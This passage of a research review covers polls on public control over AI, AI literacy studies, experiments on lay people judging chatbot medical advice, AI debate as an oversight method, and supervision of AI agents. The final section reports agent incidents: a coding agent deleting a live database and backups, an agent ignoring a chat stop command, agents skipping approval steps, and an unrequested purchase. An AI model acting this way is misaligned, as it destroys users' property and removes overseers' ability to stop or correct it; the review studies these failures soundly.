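| Want more control over how AI figures in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Are comfortable with the control they have | 19% | 38% |
| Are not sure | 26% | 4% |

Experts feel more in control of AI in their lives than the public does, but nearly half of them still say they have little or no control. Whether AI plays a part in someone's life often depends on a bank, an employer or an airport, and knowing how face recognition works doesn't help a traveller avoid it. One expert interviewed by Pew raised this worry, wondering whether a passenger can refuse to have a picture taken and still catch the flight.

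Almost equal shares of the public and AI experts wanted more control over AI, but a quarter of the public had no view, compared with hardly any of the experts. Among those with a view, about 74% of the public and 60% of the experts wanted more control. Knowledge may make experts more comfortable, though their jobs may matter too. Experts at private companies were less likely than those at universities to want more control (50% against 61%), though both were about equally likely to feel they had little or none.

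In the same surveys, McClain and colleagues found that 79% of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. The experts were guessing about other people, so this doesn't settle who is right. If they are even partly right, many people interact with AI systems without noticing and so can't override them. The public's figure had risen to 36% by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults.

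Among those who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may be better at directing chatbots, or they may do more work that chatbots are suited to, such as programming.

Pew repeated the control questions with 5,023 adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% felt they had little or no control, about the same as before. The share who wanted more control grew from 55% to 61%, while the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%, so part of the growth may come from previously unsure people deciding they wanted it.

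### Polls on control in 2026

Some of the newest polling is about society's control over powerful AI systems rather than a household's control over tasks such as renewing insurance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Someone could hold that view and still be happy to let an agent do their shopping.

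Questions of this sort also let people call everything important. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) shows that about as many people in the same poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. When pollsters make voters choose, voters lean towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI escaping human control, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank.

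Most people who want the government to regulate AI don't expect it to do so well. In the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. This low confidence matters because the usual answer to lay users' lack of knowledge is that someone better informed will check the product for them.

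*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll of US adults from May 2026. In it, 50% were not confident that most people will use AI appropriately and effectively, and only 15% were confident. On whether people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, 55% were not confident and 15% were.

Chatbot users rate their own ability more favorably. In Pew's February survey, 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 46% were somewhat confident, and 16% were not confident. The comparison is rough, since Pew asked only users this question, and "ability to use" a chatbot might only mean being able to type a question into it. Still, people seem to see a lack of competence as a problem, but mostly in other people.

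In the poll that Rainie and Anderson report, 51% of people who use large language models (the software behind chatbots) said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time. In addition, 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. These answers fit the worries of Bainbridge and of Mitchell and colleagues about fading skills, but they don't measure lost skill, because some people will feel guilty about a harmless convenience and others won't notice that they have lost a skill.

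### What people know and what they think they know

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. To test whether that confidence was justified, the researchers asked respondents which of 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%.

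If respondents had to pick "accurate" or "inaccurate" every time, 48% is about what they would have scored by guessing at random. If they could also say they weren't sure, 48% is less weak, because it would include people who knew some answers and admitted to not knowing the rest. The difference between 59% and 48% doesn't measure overconfidence, because 59% is a share of people and 48% is a share of answers that were correct.

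Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. They were far more confident than the population as a whole but scored almost exactly the same. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. That may be right, but a single survey can't show it, because confident people may be quicker to take up AI. The sample was also not random.

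The quiz was a fair test of what daily users told the researchers, which was that they understood how AI worked, not that they were good at using it. But practice with a chatbot mainly builds AI fluency, which the quiz doesn't measure, so the results don't show how well daily users work with AI.

People are not overconfident about everything. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of respondents thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a picture, video or text came from AI or a person, but 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could.

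A longer test of public knowledge, from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), had similar results. Its 25 multiple-choice questions covered where companies use AI, how it works, how it should be used and what regulations require. On average, 1,006 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and region got 53% right. Undergraduates got 68%, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, got 74%. Researchers who recruit from such websites are therefore likely to overestimate what ordinary users know.

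### Whether people who know less want AI more

Tully and colleagues built the test to find out whether people who know more about AI want to use it more. Of 301 online respondents, 64% predicted that more knowledgeable people would, and all 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

Seven studies mostly found the reverse. One compared countries, and the other six tested individuals and asked about their "receptivity" to AI, meaning their inclination to use it. The table gives results for five of these. The fourth column shows how much receptivity changed, on average, with each additional correct answer. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, shows how much of the variation in receptivity between people is associated with their test scores.

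| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 to 5 | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 Mechanical Turk workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months, from 1 to 5 | −0.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.10 | 10% |
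| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Openness to AI products, from 1 to 7 | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 Mechanical Turk workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.05 | 4% |

Studies 3 and 5 used a shorter, 17-question test. In Study 4, someone who got ten more questions right than another person would lean about one point further towards the human. This difference is noticeable, but people with the same score still differed a great deal, and in Study 5 the link was very weak.

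Tully and colleagues think the reason is a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has something like a sense of humour, and be more awed by it than someone who knows about pattern matching. In Study 4, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But the sense of magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 in the table, so most of the link in that study must have some other source.

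In Study 5, people with lower scores were slightly more open to AI than others were, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. So neither a higher opinion of AI's abilities nor less fear of it explains their openness.

Whether people who know more about AI are more or less receptive to it also depends on the task. In Study 7, with 1,006 participants, receptivity fell by 0.12 for each correct answer on the AI knowledge test when the task seemed to need human traits, such as feeling emotions. It rose by 0.08 per correct answer when the task seemed to need only abilities that people and machines share, such as computation. Comparing two insurance policies looks more like computation. If the result carries over, people who know more about AI would be readier to give that job to an agent, while people who know less would be readier to ask one for help with loneliness or their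 love lives.

Receptivity to AI differs from overreliance on it, and most of these studies didn't measure whether people would check the output. Study 2 came closest, with a scale on which 4 meant using the chatbot's essay after checking the facts and 5 meant submitting it as written. However, the analysis averaged all the answers, so it can't separate students who would use a chatbot carelessly from those who would use it more. Students with lower scores were also more likely to use it at all.

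The clearest challenge to these findings is *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026), which reanalysed the public data from Study 3, the only one of the six studies of individuals that asked about past use of real products. Tully and colleagues had averaged participants' use of five kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. For each of the first four kinds, between 65% and 78% of participants had not used one in the previous six months, while about two-thirds had used a writing assistant.

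Inouzhe Valdes analyzed writing assistants separately from less familiar AI tools. The link between knowing less about AI and having used it was strong for the less familiar tools and weak for writing assistants. His model compared people two standard deviations below the average test score with people two standard deviations above it. The predicted chance of never having used a given less familiar tool was 50% for the low scorers and 82% for the high scorers. For writing assistants, the chances were 27% and 35%, and the link was not statistically significant. It became significant with the control variables that Tully and colleagues had used, so he does not claim that it is zero. He interprets the results to mean that people who know less about AI had tried more kinds of AI product but did not clearly use chatbots more.

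This result fits the Rutgers survey, where daily users of AI scored about the same as everyone else. The result does not refute the other studies, as Inouzhe Valdes says. He also chose his analysis after the data were public, which gives a researcher some freedom to find a pattern.

Carelessness could also explain part of the result in Study 3. Someone who answers a survey at random will do badly on the test and will also appear to have used many tools that most people have never used. Tully and colleagues screened participants with an attention check, and the link held when they controlled for general knowledge, on which careless participants would also score badly. This makes carelessness less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out as part of it.

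Tully and colleagues conclude that companies may do better to aim AI products at people who know less about AI, and that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal. This advice is troubling for oversight, because a company that followed it would seek the customers least able to recognise its product's failures and would have a reason not to teach them. Inouzhe Valdes thinks the case for such targeting is much weaker for familiar chatbots than for products few people have tried. Consumer agents were still new in late 2026, so they may be closer to the unfamiliar products.

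### Wanting control and using it

People who tell a pollster they want more control over AI might mean a switch to turn it off, a human to appeal to, a say over their data, or slower AI progress overall. Pew's question covers all of these but doesn't mention what any of them would require of the person. In practice, control takes time and attention. The woman with the insurance renewal would probably have said she wanted more control, but to use the control she already had, she would have needed to read two policies on a Thursday night.

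People's stated worries about AI are also a poor guide to their behavior. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% of adults would let AI help with their daily tasks at least a little, while 61% in the same survey wanted more control over it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in the summer of 2023. Meanwhile, Rainie and Anderson report that the share who had used a large language model in the past week grew from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. People can consistently want both AI's help and more control over it, but wanting control doesn't show how much they will exercise.

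A theme of the 2022 canvassing was that most people who get a chance to control their technology don't take it. The respondents based this on experience rather than measurement. It would also be hard to measure by surveying users, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. In Pew's February 2026 survey, one adult in ten wasn't sure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. For example, a father who hasn't noticed that his agent dropped his son from the car insurance would tell a pollster that the agent works well. To learn whether he would catch such an error, researchers have to present him with one and watch what he does.

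## Experiments on non-experts judging AI advice

Researchers test whether people catch an AI system's mistakes by giving them a task with a known right answer, letting some of them use AI, and counting how many get it right. Medical advice suits these experiments because people already ask chatbots about their symptoms and doctors can agree beforehand on what a patient should do.

### A trial of medical advice

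Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors had written ten cases, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. The named conditions counted as a correct answer if at least one was on a list compiled by four other doctors.

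The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most people did two cases, and each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a case, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and the right response in under 44.2%. The control group identified the right response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which puts its success rate on conditions a little under half.

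Correct answers went missing at two points, as the table shows.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from people describing the case incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant given the gallstones case didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

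Two other people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The case was a bleed around the brain, and a sudden headache is one of the main warning signs. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of the model's inconsistency. A good doctor would have asked how the headache began, but the person who left that out had no reason to think it mattered. A little medical knowledge would have helped that person much more than knowing how language models work.

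The second loss came after a model had suggested something correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. When explaining their choices, two participants referred to the chatbot as if it were a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

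The scoring exaggerates this second loss. Participants were not penalized for listing wrong conditions, so anyone who copied down every suggestion would have been correct about 69% of the time, but most people wrote down only one or two. Choosing the right response matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the models alone beat their users by about 13 percentage points at choosing responses, compared with about 60 at naming conditions. The models also chose the wrong response in more than two cases in five, so people had good reason not to follow them blindly. Some participants handled the models well. One held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions, and others corrected the conversation after the model misinterpreted their messages.

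The participants only read about the symptoms, and a person frightened by their own symptoms might give either more or less detail. The illnesses were also common, which helps people who rely on a search engine and their own experience.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by late 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the tested models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time. Improvement would have to come from models asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

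Many tests of newer models have no human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and it understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports better results for six newer models. Their answers were acceptable 81.8% of the time with the cases' original wording, and 78.7% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely. When the patient's description had little detail, the errors shifted towards understating the urgency. As in the headache case, a model tends to reassure the user when the description leaves out a warning sign.

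Even these tests give a model a written case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that high scores on such cases imply that a model can turn a vague or misleading complaint into a medical question, an ability nobody has tested. Researchers can't easily solve this problem by having a second AI play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each case were unrelated to those of the real participants using the same models.

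People with some medical training seem to benefit much more from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% of the time for those without one. Nearly all the students had used such models before, so familiarity with AI may have helped. But medical students also know which findings to pass on and can tell a plausible diagnosis from a poor one.

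### When pairing people with AI helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks beyond medicine, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together, giving 370 comparisons in total. To put different tasks on one scale, the analysis divides each difference by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary.

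Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which they call augmentation. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. They reserve the word "synergy" for pairs that beat both, and on average they found none. Synergy is a demanding standard, because someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot usually doesn't know in advance whether they or the chatbot would be better at the task.

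The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One study shows both patterns, using the same design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

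Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Participants who could recognise birds kept most of the AI's right answers and corrected many of its wrong ones. With hotel reviews, where they did little better than guessing, they changed more right answers than wrong ones. This is a problem for lay users, who mostly ask for advice about things they are not good at.

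The type of task also mattered. The pair fell short by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but did better by 0.19 when they made something, such as a text or an image. The second figure could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Writing a letter with a chatbot may therefore go better than asking it which insurance policy to buy.

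In over 95% of the comparisons, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the shortfall again when it covered only generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI agents did the searching, reading and calculating, and by October 26, 2026, they had drawn 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Some researchers had hoped that the shortfall would disappear with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among its studies from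 2022 and 2023.

That last figure draws on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably a year or more out of date. Still, the second analysis uses almost entirely different experiments from the first and reaches the same conclusion. Results were also better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the idea that dividing the work helps is worth testing in future trials but isn't yet proven.

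### Explanations, sources and warnings

The evidence looks contradictory on whether explanations make AI systems easier to judge, as designers have long hoped. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, concludes that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

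All three findings can be true at once. Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a user accepts 70% of each, or 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Now suppose explanations make the AI more persuasive, and the user accepts 90% of each, or 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If the user does poorly without the AI, their overall score goes up, but they become a worse overseer because they reject only one of its errors instead of three.

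In the best-known experiment on this point in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made the model's answers seem better, led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, and increased their reliance on wrong answers. Links to sources and visible contradictions within an answer reduced that reliance. Blanchard and colleagues think this is because a source reduces the effort of checking an answer, while an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

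Some explanations make AI advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and checking the AI's explanation took much less work than finding the way out. Maze advice is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall. An explanation of why an insurer charges £540 gives a customer nothing so easy to check, but a list of the differences between two policies would.

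Warnings are the easiest aid to provide and among the weakest. A general warning doesn't identify which answers to doubt. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes accepted its diagnostic advice as readily as students who didn't. In another study in the review, notices made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe the specific false claims it made.

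More specific warnings work better. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues found that short descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI system tended to fail helped people spot its errors in three fields. In an experiment on choosing a car, Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues found that highlighting the low-confidence parts of a chatbot's answer helped people notice wrong information. Both aids take little effort to use, but the company has to do a lot of work to find out where its system fails, and must be willing to show customers. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that organisations will highlight their own chatbots' uncertainty.

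### Answering first, adjusting the output and training

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make a meal lower in carbohydrates by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose an answer before seeing it, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These steps reduced overreliance compared with showing everything straight away, but did not eliminate it.

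Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, rather than those who might need the help most.

Answering first doesn't guarantee independence either. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, and everyone recorded a guess before talking to a chatbot. Their statistical model estimated that people gave the chatbot's answer an average probability of 53% before the conversation and 81% after it. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether people would have moved even further toward the chatbot's answer if they hadn't.

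Letting people adjust an AI's output addresses the opposite problem, ignoring advice that is better than their own judgement. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018, people forecast students' test scores and could choose to use a statistical model that was imperfect but more accurate than most of them. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast slightly. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference.

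Participants' forecasts improved because they used the model more. But if a token amount of control is enough to persuade people to use a model, a company could offer it to make them accept a poor one. These experiments provide no evidence that being able to adjust an output makes people better at noticing when it needs adjusting.

Whether training makes up for a lack of knowledge depends on what it teaches. In a 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 and about 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short training in how to write prompts. The consultants had plenty of domain expertise, and the training seems to have made them use the tool more without making them check it better.

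Recchia and colleagues taught something closer to checking, in a tutorial that took participants a median of 18 minutes. Its advice included asking the chatbot for specific facts first, raising each possible answer in a new conversation, and asking for its reasoning. Participants then spent about seven minutes on each question, and some knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning. They still did slightly worse than if they had accepted the chatbot's original answers. The tutorial may have helped somewhat, but everyone took it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

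These results suggest that teaching people to direct a tool can leave them worse off if they don't also learn to check its output. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the system's typical failures, which was also a kind of training. It was more successful, perhaps because people learned where to look for mistakes, but the descriptions would need rewriting whenever the system changed.

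### Letting two AIs argue

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have studied how people might judge answers they could not produce or check themselves. One proposal, called debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that it will be easier for one system to expose a lie than for the other to defend it.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between AIs about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't read. The judges answered questions about the stories correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Quotations gave them solid evidence from the stories. Many everyday questions have no such text to settle them, and results have been more mixed in experiments where the debaters had no text hidden from the judges.

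Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people already have strong opinions. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one side, assigned at random. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser.

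About 75% of people who were wrong changed their minds when the single adviser argued for the right answer, but about half of those who were right gave up their answer when it argued for the wrong one. Debate made people less likely to abandon a right answer, particularly those with mainstream views. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was smaller and could have been due to chance.

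In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged one question about a little-known scientific or technical development. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on their question, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser.

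This is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing at random, so people who became less sure of their first guess and picked again would also have improved. The percentages correspond to about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, which is too few to rule out chance as the explanation for either the difference between 57.6% and 50% or the final gap between the two groups.

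Both experiments also made the single adviser wrong half the time. This is a fair way to study persuasion, but a poor model of a chatbot that is right on most questions. Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic chatbot, whose own answers were right on three of each person's four questions. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Half of them also read arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate, before talking to it.

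| Experiment | How often the single AI was right | Accuracy with the single AI | Accuracy with arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | about 50% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 69% | 73% |

In the first two experiments, someone who always believed the single AI would have been right half the time. In the third, they would have been right 75% of the time, and neither group beat that. The improvement from 69% to 73% was also too small to rule out chance.

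Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the chatbot had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the chatbot had answered correctly. At those rates, by the formula for when overriding helps, participants would have been more accurate than the chatbot only if it had been right less than about two-thirds of the time.

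In 20 of the 72 cases, people were lucky because the chatbot switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 40, they noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them. Non-experts can therefore sometimes reach the right answer when a chatbot argues for a wrong one, even on questions about contract law.

People who read both arguments relied less on the chatbot when it was wrong, so they did better on those questions. But they became more sceptical of the chatbot in general, without getting noticeably better at judging when to trust it. They moved less towards its answers whether it was right or wrong, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

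Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes per claim, which may be reasonable for a decision about surgery but not for every email an assistant drafts. Another AI could do the judging instead, but when Carro and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges, debate helped some and made others less accurate. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Groups of human judges who voted after a debate, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, improved their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion afterwards brought no further improvement. A person at home could ask several friends to judge the arguments separately, though few people would do so for a routine question.

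### Overrating one's own performance

Many of these aids depend on people knowing when they need help, and AI seems to interfere with this. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately.

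That last result gives some reason to doubt that AI literacy will make people better at overseeing AI. It resembles the Rutgers survey, in which daily users were much more confident than others but no better informed. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that learning about AI causes overconfidence.

Other experiments also found a gap between people's opinion of the AI and how well they did with it. In the medical trial, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, though they were no better at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions. In the car-buying experiment, people were happier with the chatbot than with ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a product gives good advice.

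Checking can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Participants then became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Those who also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims did no better overall. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they have just read, a confirmation bias that the paper's title refers to.

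People tend to be more confident when they are right, but they can still be overconfident. Bean and colleagues' participants were more confident on average when they had chosen the right response. Among Carro and colleagues' judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right. About 28% of these judges put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75.0% of that group were right. Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence after both debates and advice from a single adviser, and it was worst among the most confident people. Debate reduced it.

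### One session and many

Nearly all these experiments lasted at most an hour or two, while people consult the same chatbot for months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

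Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that such trials tend to mix together. The immediate effect is the difference that help makes the first time someone has it. The habituation effect is the difference between having help for the hundredth time and having it for the first time, on the same kind of decision. Added together, they give the total effect of having the algorithm all along:

**total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect**

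Suppose a symptom checker raises people's accuracy by ten percentage points on first use, but they then grow careless and lose six of those points. The net gain is four points, but a one-session experiment would measure a gain close to ten. Repeated use could also raise accuracy, if people learn which answers to distrust. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills implies a loss, while people who hope that practice builds AI fluency expect a gain.

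A fourth quantity, the skilling effect, compares people who have just lost access to the algorithm with people who never had it. A negative result would mean that using the algorithm had made people worse at doing the task on their own. A trial that gives someone help on a random half of their decisions can't measure any of this properly, because what they learn or forget in one half carries over into the other.

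Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the algorithm throughout, never giving it to others, and introducing or withdrawing it at different times for the rest. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. A hospital can keep a diagnostic program unchanged, but companies replace the models behind consumer chatbots every few months. A researcher who found that chatbot users had become more careless or more skilful would have to work out how much of the change came from the new model.

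## Experiments on non-experts supervising AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is harder than judging a chatbot's answer because the supervisor has to judge a series of steps, some of which finish before anyone could react and some of which can't be undone. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent allowed only to report would have returned a list. The paper argues that what a person can do about a failure depends heavily on how much the agent completes between the moments when the user is involved, as well as on how capable the model is.

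Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers oversee agents at several stages. They set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it live and review the result afterwards. Experiments in 2026 tested people at most of these stages, though the participants often knew more about agents than typical household users do.

### Not seeing, seeing too late and failing to stop

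Wang and colleagues took 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. In 453 incidents the user was involved in each thing the system did, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242 the system took the lead. Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens once something has gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Incidents | Incidents where the system took the lead | Example |
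|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people | 152 | 38 | A coding agent reversed a security check, and more than 170 apps went out with the flaw |
| The problem was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Someone tried to stop the system or bring in a human, and failed | 42 | 17 | A telecoms firm's software kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
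| Nobody could undo the action or put it right | 42 | 20 | An agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not restore the place |

These failures need different remedies. A clearer display might have exposed the reversed security check, but no display would help someone with only nine seconds to act. That case needed a pause before the deletion, or an agent that couldn't delete backups.

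A stop command can fail when the user types it into the same chat as every other instruction, because nothing forces the agent to obey it. A researcher found this in February 2026, when an agent deleted her inbox. A real stop has to work from outside the agent. Even then, people may hesitate to use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, and proposes a button that briefly interrupts the system and then lets it resume. The paper does not test either idea on users.

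Approval prompts don't prevent all of these failures. Wang and colleagues describe agents that skipped the approval step and systems that had none before the one operation that mattered. Users may also approve actions without checking them.

The counts include only reported incidents, so they can't show how common each failure is. The first row is probably the most undercounted, because errors that nobody notices don't get reported. One incident can also appear in several rows.

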